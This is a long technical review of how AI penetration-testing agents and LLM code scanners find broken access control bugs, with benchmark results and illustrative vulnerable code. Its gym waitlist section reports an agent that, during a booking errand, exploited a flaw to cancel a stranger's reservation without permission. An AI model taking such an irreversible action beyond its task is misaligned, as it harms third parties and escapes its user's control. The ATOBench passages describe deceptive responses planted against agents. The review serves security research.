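Developers tend to show people the functions meant for them, so what a role can do in the interface is usually good evidence of what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent that had first browsed Easy!Appointments as a secretary would have had grounds to report as a violation that the API let secretaries change other people's appointments.

However, the agents' notes have the same two weaknesses as recorded traffic. First, an existing flaw can look like normal behaviour. If the clinic's home page mistakenly listed everybody's recent visits, the agent browsing as a patient would record that patients can see all visits. The validator would then classify Omar's access to visit 417 as expected.

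Ndebugre's tests give some idea of how often servers allow more than their developers intended. Ndebugre compared the servers' behaviour with the inferred policy on 20 endpoints of Juice Shop and VAmPI, two deliberately vulnerable applications, using four kinds of caller, from anonymous visitors to administrators. The servers enforced access control properly on 13 endpoints and were too permissive on seven, one of which gave an ordinary user 1,590 user records. A tool that learned only from the servers' responses would have recorded access to any of the seven it reached as permitted. The share of overly permissive endpoints should be lower in software that isn't deliberately vulnerable.

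The problem is worse if a tool keeps learning while attacks are under way. In the simulation by Lin and colleagues, the simplest monitor accepted any access that had succeeded before, and it caught only 32.75% of forbidden requests. Attackers made most forbidden requests four times, which would explain the result if the monitor flagged the first attempt, recorded its success and accepted the next three. By the end, the monitor accepted every access that had been forbidden at the start. XBOW's second design should be less affected, because its agents learn what is normal before they attack.

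The other weakness is that a permitted access can look forbidden if no test account uses it. If none of the test accounts belongs to a parent, the agents will record that patients see only their own visits, and the validator may later report a father for opening his daughter's. Lin and colleagues' full method flagged no requests from people with delegated access when the traffic contained both the grant and a list showing the object, but it flagged every request from legitimate users whose supporting evidence had expired.

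A developer could catch both errors by reading the list of inferred permissions before the attack begins. Correcting the line about parents would take a minute and might prevent dozens of false alarms. Muñoz does not mention such a step. Another option is to infer the rules from the source code, as Duarte and colleagues do, though the code can contain the mistake the tool is meant to find.

### The base-rate problem

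Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real bugs are rare. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 successful probes, of which 10 expose real bugs and 990 are accesses that the application permits. A judge that recognises 90% of the bugs and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted accesses would report 9 real bugs and about 50 false alarms.

- It reports 0.90 × 10 = 9 real bugs.
- It also reports 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50, permitted accesses.
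- Its precision is 9 / (9 + 49.5), or about 15%.

Somebody who reads "5% false positive rate" might expect 95% of the reports to be right, when in fact about 85% are wrong. The general formula is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the share of judged accesses that are bugs, *r* is the share of bugs that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of permitted accesses that the judge wrongly flags. When *b* is small, precision depends far more on *f* than on *r*. A judge that recognised all ten bugs would raise precision only to 17%. To make half the reports correct, the tool would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.9%.

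Ndebugre measured *f* for several models in a setting close to this one. A single agent called a model for every request to VAmPI to decide whether to block it. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, wrongly blocked 10.7% of harmless requests, while the larger Sonnet and Opus each blocked 0.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that anyone can download, blocked 50%. The table applies these rates to the example, still assuming that the judge recognises nine of the ten bugs.

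| Permitted accesses wrongly flagged | Real bugs reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10.7% | 9 | 106 | 8% |
| 50% | 9 | 495 | 2% |

The measured rates are rough because Ndebugre tested the models repeatedly on a small, fixed set of requests. The 0.5% rate is three wrong decisions in 600. Ndebugre also found a cheaper remedy than using a larger model. Ordinary code decided most requests, using ownership facts from the database, and called Haiku only for the rest. With this setup, the guard wrongly blocked none of 600 harmless requests.

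Precision also depends on the application. On a practice application where 500 of the 1,000 probes exposed bugs, the same judge, with its 5% error rate, would report 450 real bugs and wrongly flag 25 permitted accesses, a precision of 95%. High precision on deliberately vulnerable software, or on a program like Easy!Appointments where most endpoints had a flaw, therefore does not imply high precision on a well-built application.

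A tool can improve the judge's precision by sending it fewer harmless accesses. It can probe only private objects and use ordinary code to discard refused requests. If the judge received 290 permitted accesses instead of 990, it would produce about 15 false alarms, and its precision would rise to 38%.

Adding a second judge helps less when both judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent and the tool reported only accesses that both flagged, it would report about 8 real bugs and 2 or 3 permitted accesses, a precision of 77%. But two copies of a model that both lack the fact that Omar is Lena's father will tend to make the same mistake about him.

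### ATOBench

A judge also depends on the server's responses, which can mislead it, as the reply from the clinic's phone form would. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI penetration-testing agents cope with misleading responses. Such responses can be accidental, but some defenders now plant false information to confuse these agents.

The researchers gave the agent three tasks and placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between it and Juice Shop. The server carried out every request as usual, but in half of the runs the proxy altered certain responses before they reached the agent. The flaw remained, and the agent could still find evidence of it.

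- In the **basket** task, one customer can read another's shopping basket. The first two times the agent did this, the proxy made the response look like the agent's own, empty basket. The third attempt returned the real one.
- In the **token** task, the token that a user receives at login contains a hash, or scrambled version, of the user's password. The proxy removed the hash from the first such token, but a later login would return it.
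- In the **SQL injection** task, the proxy replaced the response to every recognised attack with a failed login or an empty search result. An attack written in a different form could still get through.

Five models each attempted every task 15 times with the original responses and 15 times with altered ones, for a total of 450 runs in 225 pairs. The models were GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Chinese companies. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls in the basket task and 40 in the others. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw, reported it, and based the report on what happened in the run. Language models graded the reports, and a human security expert checked all 450.

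| Task | Success with original responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Token | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| SQL injection | 44.0% | 0% |

In the basket task, the one that involves BOLA, the difference is four runs out of 75 and could be due to chance. The results also varied by model. GLM-5.2 did better with altered responses than without, Qwen3.7-Max did much worse, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did equally well. It is more informative to look at the pairs in which the agent succeeded with the original responses and then encountered an altered one. The agent still succeeded in 13 of the 21 such pairs with a usable result, or 62%.

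Agents that checked further often recovered. In 39 of the 75 basket runs with altered responses, the agent followed up in a way that could expose the deception. It obtained direct evidence in 25 of those runs and wrote a supported report in 22.

For SQL injection, the typical run with altered responses had 14 more actions than its paired run, nine of them repetitions, but no agent proved the flaw. The number of requests an agent makes is therefore a poor sign of how thoroughly it has verified a finding. The basket task was also more forgiving by design, because repeating the request a third time returned the true response.

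The deceptive responses in the basket task mislead the agent about whether its access succeeded. Whether the access was permitted is not in doubt, since any model can guess that a stranger's basket is private. Every run contained a real flaw, so the experiment does not measure how often an agent would report a permitted access as forbidden. Even with truthful responses, the agents completed the basket task less than half the time. They had to find the vulnerable endpoint themselves, so some of those failures may have happened before they had an access to judge.

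## How often do general penetration-testing agents find these bugs?

A general penetration-testing agent is a language model that runs commands, writes scripts, and decides after each response what to try next. How often such agents find broken access control depends heavily on the test. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), an ordinary coding agent solved all 15 tasks involving IDOR in a public set of practice applications. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used 132 real bugs in disguised open-source programs, the best agent succeeded in only 23% of its attempts, even though it could read the source code in half of those attempts.

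### Choosing the next request

BOLABuster and Cloudflare's scanner follow a fixed sequence from specification to test to verdict. A general agent needs only a web address and a goal, and it can use clues that a pipeline's designer did not foresee. At the clinic, it might find a developer's comment in the login page containing a test account's password, log in, notice the number 418 in the address of a visit and try 417. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) describes such a task, in which a comment about deleting a test account gave the agent the login it needed to reach an IDOR.

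The disadvantage is less certain coverage. A pipeline works through a list of endpoints, so its operator can see which ones it has tested. If an agent reports nothing about the endpoint for deleting notes, it may never have tried to delete one, and the endpoint could still be vulnerable. Agents also get sidetracked. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent discovered at step 9 that it could open the receipt for any order. It spent the next six steps guessing at other pages, such as `/admin` and `/debug`, and didn't reach the receipt it needed until step 22.

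Results also vary from run to run. Dhakal and colleagues ran the same agent twice on 104 tasks. It solved 70 each time, but only 59 in both runs and another 22 in just one. Adding more structure can make results more consistent. When Bouchari and colleagues added a component that plans the attack and another that reviews each step, their agent solved 16 tasks in all three runs, up from 12. The number it solved at least once stayed at 19.

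The agent in Jaswal and Baghel's *AWE* (2026) is a compromise between the two designs. A language model decides which kinds of vulnerability to look for, and a specialised module follows a set procedure for each kind. The IDOR module logs in and compares the responses for different object identifiers. AWE took 53 seconds per task on average, compared with 191 for MAPTA, a free-roaming agent from David and Gervais's *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025). It was also better at cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in another user's browser. However, AWE solved 54 tasks and MAPTA solved 80, and Jaswal and Baghel found MAPTA substantially better at privilege escalation. AWE's modules work largely independently, so it cannot combine steps such as logging in with a default password, exploiting an IDOR and then gaining a higher role. AWE also used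 an older and weaker model, so not all of the difference is due to the design.

### The XBOW benchmark

These numbers come from a benchmark that XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, released in 2024. It consists of 104 small web applications, each packaged in a Docker container with everything it needs to run. Each application has a planted vulnerability and a flag, a secret string that an agent should be able to obtain only by exploiting the vulnerability. An agent solves the task if it retrieves the flag.

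Narisetty and Kore counted 15 tasks tagged IDOR and 14 tagged privilege escalation in the benchmark. A task can have several tags, and the 104 tasks have 165 in total. For example, a task that requires logging in with a default password before exploiting an IDOR is tagged for both weaknesses. Because a task could count toward both IDOR and privilege escalation, the results for the two classes can't simply be added together. Narisetty and Kore also gave each task one primary class, which was IDOR for 14 tasks and privilege escalation for 10, so between 24 and 29 different tasks involve at least one of the two.

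About 40 of the applications no longer build or run without repairs. Each research group made its own repairs, so the groups did not test exactly the same software.

The table shows results from five studies. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, with no special features for security testing. The "planner design" is the most structured of the agents that Bouchari and colleagues built.

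| System | Model | Tasks | Solved overall | Solved in access-control classes | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 104 | 76.9% | 24 of 29 "broken authorization" tasks (83%) | $21.38 |
| AWE | Claude Sonnet 4 | 104 | 51.9% | No separate figure | $7.73 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 104 | 67.3% | IDOR 70.0%, privilege escalation 75.0% | $27.71 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 104 | 79.8% | IDOR 86.7%, privilege escalation 82.1% | $50.49 |
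| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 104 | 92.3% | IDOR 100%, privilege escalation 89.3% | $69.53 |
| Mako | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 104 | 100% | IDOR 100%, privilege escalation 100% | $478.99 for the whole campaign |
| Planner design | GPT-5 | 30, of which 4 IDOR | 63% in at least one of three runs | See below | About $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30, of which 4 IDOR | 63% | See below | About $38 |

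The Codex figures are averages of two runs, so each model made 30 attempts across the 15 IDOR tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 21, GPT-5.2 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 30. For privilege escalation, the three models succeeded in 21, 23 and 25 of 28 attempts.

MAPTA's 83% is not directly comparable with these numbers because David and Gervais's group of 29 tasks also includes path traversal, in which an attacker gets the server to return files from outside the intended folder.

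Bouchari and colleagues attribute their agents' failures to cross-site scripting, command injection, blind SQL injection, business logic and race conditions. Their sample has 11 tasks in those classes, and the agents failed 11 tasks in total, so they probably solved all four IDOR tasks.

Mako's perfect score is the hardest to interpret. Narisetty and Kore, who work for the company that sells Mako, report that about 50 of its 180 tools were new or substantially improved during work on these 104 tasks. When Mako failed a task, an automated loop diagnosed the failure, built or improved a tool and ran the agent again, though they do not claim that the loop wrote every tool unaided. They acknowledge that some tools contain knowledge specific to these applications, and that Mako solved some tasks in one run but not in another. The score shows that Mako could eventually solve every task, but it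 does not measure how well Mako would do on its first attempt at an unfamiliar application. Outsiders cannot test that because the code is closed.

### Specialised designs and plain coding agents

MAPTA's full design has a coordinator that plans the attack, helpers that carry it out and a validator that checks the result. Other systems add a memory, a library of attack techniques or a search over possible attack paths. Their developers often introduce a new design and a newer model at the same time, so a higher score could be due to either. Dhakal and colleagues tried to separate these effects by running Codex with the same models that two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, used.

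| Model | Specialised system | Codex, average run | Codex, solved in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA, 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised systems were ahead by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Switching Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points. Part of that gain may be due to a higher spending limit, which was $5 per task for GPT-5.5 and $0.75 for GPT-5. But GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

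The choice of coding agent also mattered more than MAPTA's design. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks per run, while OpenCode and Pi averaged 55.5 and 52. MAPTA solved 80. Extra instructions about security testing did not help Codex, which then solved between 58 and 68 tasks per run.

Even the 9.6 points may overstate the benefit of MAPTA's design. Dhakal and colleagues used MAPTA's published score instead of running it themselves. That score came from GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Codex ran at medium. David and Gervais also ran MAPTA as a single agent on this benchmark, because the applications were simple, and used the full team only for assessments of real software with access to the source code. The helpers and the validator therefore cannot explain MAPTA's lead here.

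Specialised designs may still be useful. MAPTA cost less per run than Codex with the same model, and the planner design solved tasks more consistently than a single agent. But anyone who sells or publishes such a system should show that it beats a plain coding agent with the same model. Nobody has made that comparison for access control on an identical set of tasks.

### What the flag leaves out

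Suppose the clinic were a task in the benchmark, with the flag in the notes on Lena's visit. An agent logged in as Omar opens visit 417 and sees the flag. The flag confirms that the agent has found the planted bug, so it can stop without checking whether Omar is allowed to read the notes, for example because he is Lena's father.

The flag thus removes the biggest problem for the oracles in the previous section. It also makes the task easier because the agent knows from the start that the application has a vulnerability, so it has good reason to keep looking. David and Gervais also gave MAPTA each task's description, which occasionally contained a hint.

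The benchmark does not penalise false alarms. It has no secure applications, and an agent that wrongly suspected ten other endpoints before finding the flag would get the same score as one that went straight to it. The scores therefore measure recall on planted bugs, not precision. David and Gervais acknowledge that MAPTA could still produce false positives in real applications, where a transaction that seems to bypass authorization may be intended. They suggest planting recognisable markers throughout an application, much as BACScan does, so that a tool can confirm what an attack has reached.

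The costs in the table are also lower than they would be for a secure application. Codex with GPT-5.5 spent an average of $0.44 on tasks it solved and $3.47 on tasks it did not, because it kept searching until it gave up or used up its budget. With no bug to find, every run would continue until one of those points.

### Real bugs in disguise

A model may also do well because it has seen a bug before. Developers publish details of the vulnerabilities they fix, and those details can end up in a model's training data. Researchers who use the XBOW benchmark plant a new random flag for each run, so a model cannot recall the flag. It could still recall how to solve the task. David and Gervais found no solutions to the benchmark online in 2025, but by July 2026 Narisetty and Kore could cite a public collection of solving traces from BoxPwnr, an agent that had solved 101 of the tasks. Dhakal and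 colleagues name prior knowledge of the tasks as a possible problem with their results.

Yang and colleagues built the AnonVul benchmark to reduce this problem. It contains 132 open-source software vulnerabilities that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. All are business-logic flaws, in which a request breaks a rule specific to the application, and many are authorization failures. One, in the log-management program Graylog, let a user with read-only rights create a login token for an administrator.

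The researchers prepared each task in several steps.

1. They used the public report, the repair and the code to write down who must not be able to do what.
2. They built a working copy of the vulnerable application, with invented users and data.
3. They removed names, version numbers and other details that could identify the software, but kept its roles, permissions and workflows. Graylog became "operations-console", with a different path for the vulnerable endpoint.
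4. They added a hidden monitor that detects the forbidden effect, such as a user obtaining a token that belongs to somebody else.
5. They checked that a known attack triggered the monitor on the vulnerable version and not on the repaired one.

Each agent attempted every task twice, once with only the running application and once with the source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The table shows how often each agent found the intended bug.

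| Model | Agent | Running application only | With source code | Both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 19.7% | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 15.9% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 11.4% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-swe-agent | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | mini-swe-agent | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | mini-swe-agent | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

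All six together found 63 of the 132 bugs. More time and money made little difference. The researchers retried ten of the unsolved tasks, adding two newer models and allowing an hour and $50 per attempt, but only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the 160 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark didn't measure what that model can do.

The agents' success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on access-control bugs than on other bugs. The rate for all bugs was 14.6%, so the rate for access-control bugs must lie between about 15% and 26%. The only two bugs that all six systems found were an access-control flaw in the chat program Open WebUI and a privilege escalation in Keycloak, which manages logins.

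The researchers restored the software names in 20 of the tasks to measure the effect of recognising the software. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. In 24% of the attempts with names, the agent explicitly drew on knowledge of past vulnerabilities or typical flaws in that product.

Some of the gain came from knowing the product in general, so it does not show that the agents had memorised half of the answers. On the file server Copyparty, the agents succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it, and one of the successful agents had recalled the program's search API. Names could also mislead the agents. In 17 cases an agent succeeded without the name and failed with it, compared with 64 cases of the reverse. Such knowledge can help a tester of well-known software, but no model will have read about the clinic's private application, so the results without names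 are the better guide there.

Agents most often failed because they did not work out the relevant rule. This accounted for 35% of unsuccessful attempts overall and 59% of those by Opus 4.8. For example, in Gitea, a program for hosting code, a collaborator with read-only rights could open an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but missed this one because it never worked out that the collaborator should be denied access.

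Other failures were the kind a pipeline is designed to avoid. The online shop Spree had a flaw that let one anonymous shopper read another's completed order. GLM 5.2 found the relevant code, then tried invented order numbers in 106 actions and got only 404s. It never placed an order to get a real number, which is the first step of a two-account test. In another task, it deleted a login key as the key's owner before trying to delete it as another user, so the key was already gone by the second attempt.

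AnonVul also gives some indication of how reliable the agents' reports are, because an agent could submit an attack as proof of what it had found. Kimi K2.6 did so in only 6% of its attempts, and 88% of those submissions demonstrated the intended bug. Opus 4.8 submitted an attack in about half of its attempts, and 48% of its submissions demonstrated the intended bug, compared with 32% of GPT-5.4's and 10% of MiniMax M2.5's. These percentages may understate precision, because a submission that demonstrated a different real bug counted as a failure. But every application had at least one bug, so the agents would presumably do worse on secure ones.

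### The gym waitlist

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an agent had exploited an access-control flaw while doing an everyday errand. A man identified as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. He used it with Anthropic's Claude (Opus 4.6, according to Willison, 2026).

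According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), a user named Andrew asked an AI agent to book a class, and it soon reported that it could reserve places well before the gym's normal booking window. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the spot of the first person in line, which moved Andrew up to third.

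Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it apologised and said it could not. He had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

In the clinic's terms, this was BOLA, and the cancellation was a modification violation. The agent's test resembled a cross-user probe, except that the other user was a stranger. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues had avoided the risk to strangers on live websites by attacking only their own second account.

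The public account comes largely from what Andrew told the ABC and from the agent's messages. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User* reports that the company behind the booking software told the ABC it does not discuss specific security matters. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Engadget published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. IBTimes UK, in *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, found no reports of charges and no public statement by an Australian regulator or police force calling the incident an attack. It also says Andrew took first place on the waitlist, which contradicts the agent's message that he had moved from fourth to third.

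## What changes when the model can read the source code?

The agents tested on AnonVul found more bugs when they could also read the source code. The code lists every endpoint, including those that no page links to, and shows which checks apply to each one. Reading the code also requires no test accounts and cannot damage anybody's data.

Code can show which attack to try, too. Suppose the clinic deletes notes with this function:

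```
@app.delete("/visits/<int:visit_id>/notes/<int:note_id>")
@login_required
def delete_note(visit_id, note_id):
    visit = Visit.query.get(visit_id)
    if visit.patient_id != current_user.patient_id:
        abort(403)
    note = Note.query.get(note_id)
    db.session.delete(note)
    db.session.commit()
    return "", 204
```

The function checks that the visit belongs to the caller, then deletes the note with the given number, even if that note is on another visit. In the two-user script described earlier, Omar tries to delete note 12 on Lena's visit 431. He would get a 403, and the endpoint would look safe. But if he combined his own visit number, 418, with Lena's note number, the server would delete her note. A reader of the code can see that the function never checks whether the note belongs to the visit, while an outside tester would have to think of mixing the two numbers.

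A check that seems to be missing from a function may run somewhere else, for example in a component that handles every request before the function does, so somebody still has to send a request to confirm the flaw. BACFuzz, a grey-box fuzzer, both sends requests and watches the database queries.

### Where coding agents went wrong in 2025

Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) tested Claude Code and Codex on large open-source applications. Semgrep sells code-scanning software that competes with such agents. In a short prompt, its researchers told the agent that the code contained several IDORs and asked it to find them all, which may have encouraged false reports.

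The agents found 15 previously unknown IDORs and raised 93 false alarms, a precision of about 14%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 was right in 13 of 59 reports, Codex with GPT-5-Codex in 2 of 44, and Codex with the older o4-mini in none of 5. The researchers had to check more than 100 reports by hand, and the false ones looked plausible. Running the same prompt again produced partly different findings.

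The researchers sorted the reports into four levels of difficulty, according to where the application makes its access decision. The table shows how many reports were real at each level.

| Where the access check is | Claude Code | Codex, GPT-5-Codex | Codex, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 | No reports |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 4 |
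| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| Applied automatically by the framework or shared code | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 | No reports |

(Claude Code's column adds up to 14 real bugs, one more than Semgrep's total.)

At the two harder levels, only 1 of 52 reports described a real flaw. The agents usually judged a function without following its calls into other files. In a typical false alarm, a function fetched a project by its number with no visible check, but it called another function that refused anyone except the project's owner. At the hardest level, the check was in a parent class or a configuration file and ran without a call the agents could follow. The agents also reported data that was intentionally public.

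One of the real bugs was in Indico, a program for managing conferences. The code stored the caller in a variable called `user`, then overwrote it with the person whose profile the caller had requested. The permission check therefore tested whether that person could edit their own profile, which was always true. Claude Code did best on bugs like this one, where the whole mistake is within one function.

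### From false alarms to missed bugs

By June 2026 the agents' main weakness had changed. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compares how well several models and Semgrep's own product, Multimodal, detect IDORs. Multimodal first uses conventional program analysis to list an application's endpoints, then has a model examine them. The models tested without Multimodal received a prompt with advice on what to look for, but no list of endpoints.

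| Setup | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Multimodal with GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| Multimodal with Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | 39% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 37% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8/4.7 | 28% |
| Five other models | 17% to 23% |

Semgrep cautions that this was one run on one dataset. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), from the same month, reports precision and recall separately, although its figures may include other kinds of vulnerability. With a detailed prompt, Opus 4.8 had a precision of 71.4% but a recall of 12.6%. Inside Multimodal, its precision was similar, at 69.4%, and its recall was 43.5%. Semgrep attributes most of the gain to the list of endpoints, because a model that chooses where to look can overlook up to 90% of them.

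The pattern held in August in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), which uses 275 code locations from four applications. A human reviewer had judged 144 of them to be real IDORs. Across 17 setups without Multimodal, precision ranged from 68.0% to 88.9% and recall from 6.7% to 38.2%. Anthropic's Mythos, which Semgrep could run only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, found 20 of the 144 IDORs. The comparison is not entirely fair to Mythos because Claude Security was looking for many kinds of vulnerability and Semgrep scored its reports by a different method.

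Semgrep (2026) reports a recall of 59.9% for Multimodal and 13.9% for Mythos on the same locations. Multimodal's precision was lower, at 57.5% against 80.1%. It found 63 IDORs that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three of its runs. In one recurring pattern, also seen in the clinic's `delete_note`, the code authorizes access to a parent object and then changes a child object without checking that the child belongs to that parent.

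These scores come from a company testing its own product, and they are not stable. Semgrep's August 2026 article on the model GLM-5.3 reports a recall of 58.8% for Claude Opus 5, but the larger comparison 11 days later reports 38.2%. Semgrep says its rule for matching reports to known bugs affected the results enough to require new runs. The pattern of high precision and low recall is more credible than the ranking of individual models, because it appears in nearly every setup without Multimodal.

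In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models each scanned the hardest of the four applications five times. All five models found 4 of its 27 real IDORs, some but not all found another 4, and none found the remaining 19. Multimodal found only two of those 19.

Finding about half of the missed bugs required following a request through several parts of the code, but the rest were as simple as the ones the models found. The models reported every missing ownership check on file downloads, a common textbook example of an IDOR, but overlooked the same mistake on endpoints for documents, prompts and tools.

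The researchers also fixed the bugs that the models had found and scanned the code again, and the models no longer reported them. The models were therefore responding to the missing check, not just to code that looked familiar. They had recognised the flaw in one place but failed to apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

### ABSENTIA

ABSENTIA makes the model examine every route, or endpoint, it can find. Duarte and colleagues designed it for developers checking their own code, so it never runs the application. It uses MiniMax-2.5, a model an organisation can run on its own machines.

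1. An agent identifies the application's framework, database library and login system, and works out whether access depends on ownership, roles or both.
2. Two agents find out how this application's code declares routes, reads user input, checks permissions and queries the database. Ordinary code searches for those expressions and builds a graph that links each route to the files and lines behind it.
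3. A separate agent examines each route. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee, such as "only the visit's patient or a receptionist may read a visit". It then looks for the code that enforces each property and tries to describe a request that the server would accept even though the property forbids it.
4. Further agents look for weaknesses that become serious only when an attacker combines two routes.

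Step 3 replaces the vague question of whether some code looks insecure with a specific claim that the agent can try to disprove. Duarte and colleagues call this "invariant falsification". The claim is still the agent's guess, based on evidence such as a `patient_id` column in the table of visits.

The researchers tested ABSENTIA on BAC-Bench, their collection of 30 published flaws in 25 projects. Each flaw comes with the code from before and after the developers fixed it. A tool gets full credit only if it reports the flaw in the old version and not in the new one.

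| Method | Bugs found | Found, and fixed version left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Undirected agent, same model | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Semgrep's rule-based scanner | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The rule-based scanners read all the code, and Semgrep produced 6,398 reports, but their general rules do not cover which users own which resources in a particular application. The undirected agent had the opposite problem of incomplete coverage. The applications had a median of 220 routes, but the agent used an average of only 59 of its 200 available turns, and in 24 of 30 runs it stopped because it judged the job complete.

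A further experiment separated the effect of visiting every route from the effect of invariant falsification.

| Method | Bugs found | Reports per application | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the improvement in recall came from visiting every route. Falsification removed about a third of the reports without reducing the number of known bugs found. Broader coverage also produced more false alarms. A reviewer would have to read 77 reports per application, and only about half of them would be correct.

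Even that share may be too high. Claude Opus 4.8 made the judgements in the last column, and a security researcher then checked a sample without seeing its answers. The researcher confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports in the sample, while the model had confirmed 50%. The researcher also confirmed 43% of the reports written without falsification, so the sample does not support the claim that falsification improved precision.

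The comparison does not hold effort constant. A separate agent for each route does far more work than one agent that stops after 59 turns, and a typical ABSENTIA run cost $44. Semgrep's figures have the same limitation, since they imply that Multimodal spent almost three times as much in total as the same model with a prompt. But more effort without direction may not help much. On Semgrep's hardest application, 25 scans by five models found 8 of the 27 bugs, only one more than the best model found alone.

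Systematic coverage also left 11 of ABSENTIA's 30 bugs unreported. In three cases the route was missing from the graph, so no agent examined it. In the other eight an agent read the vulnerable route but did not report the flaw. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, reported 22 of the bugs instead of 19 when given the 27 routes in the graph, but it did not recover the three missing routes.

### Checking the model's reasons

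A model can also be reassured by code that only resembles an access check. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, give an example from a business-intelligence platform, where any user could delete another user's access token. The clinic would have the same flaw if it decided whether Omar could delete a note with this line:

```
if not can_delete(current_user, {"patient_id": current_user.patient_id}):
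    abort(403)
```

The line checks whether Omar may delete a note that belongs to Omar, which is always true. It never checks the note he wants to delete.

Their tool, FLINT, accepts a model's claim that an endpoint may be vulnerable, but verifies any claim that it is protected. The model lists the stored objects that an endpoint reads or changes and cites the lines that restrict access to them. Ordinary code then traces where the values in those lines come from. In the example, both values in the check come from the caller rather than the stored note, so FLINT rejects the check. A valid check must involve both the caller and the right object, and it must take effect on every path to the data. After a rejection, the model may cite another check, which FLINT verifies in the same way.

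FLINT also compares endpoints that handle the same type of object. In a Mattermost plugin, editing or deleting a comment required the caller to own it, but restoring a deleted comment did not. FLINT inferred the intended policy from the edit and delete endpoints. This kind of inference would fail if the developers had forgotten the check everywhere.

FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 open-source applications. The researchers confirmed each one with a working attack on their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges that the endpoint accepted. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. The researchers reported all 112 to the developers.

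On five whole applications, FLINT reported a definite problem in 385 of 786 request-handling functions. That is far too many to review, so FLINT ranks its reports. The researchers read the 24 reports in which the model's output acknowledged the flaw and described an attack. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact and nine were wrong.

The researchers also tested FLINT on 69 endpoints, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. They ran Claude Code and Codex on the same DeepSeek model as FLINT and let both read the whole application, but told them which endpoint to examine. The percentages are averages across 35 projects.

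| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Same model, given only FLINT's code excerpt | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |

The agents did better than FLINT, although Claude Code cost four to five times as much. FLINT often failed to recognise a new check as sufficient. Both this result and ABSENTIA's show that an ordinary agent can judge access control fairly well once it is directed to the right endpoint.

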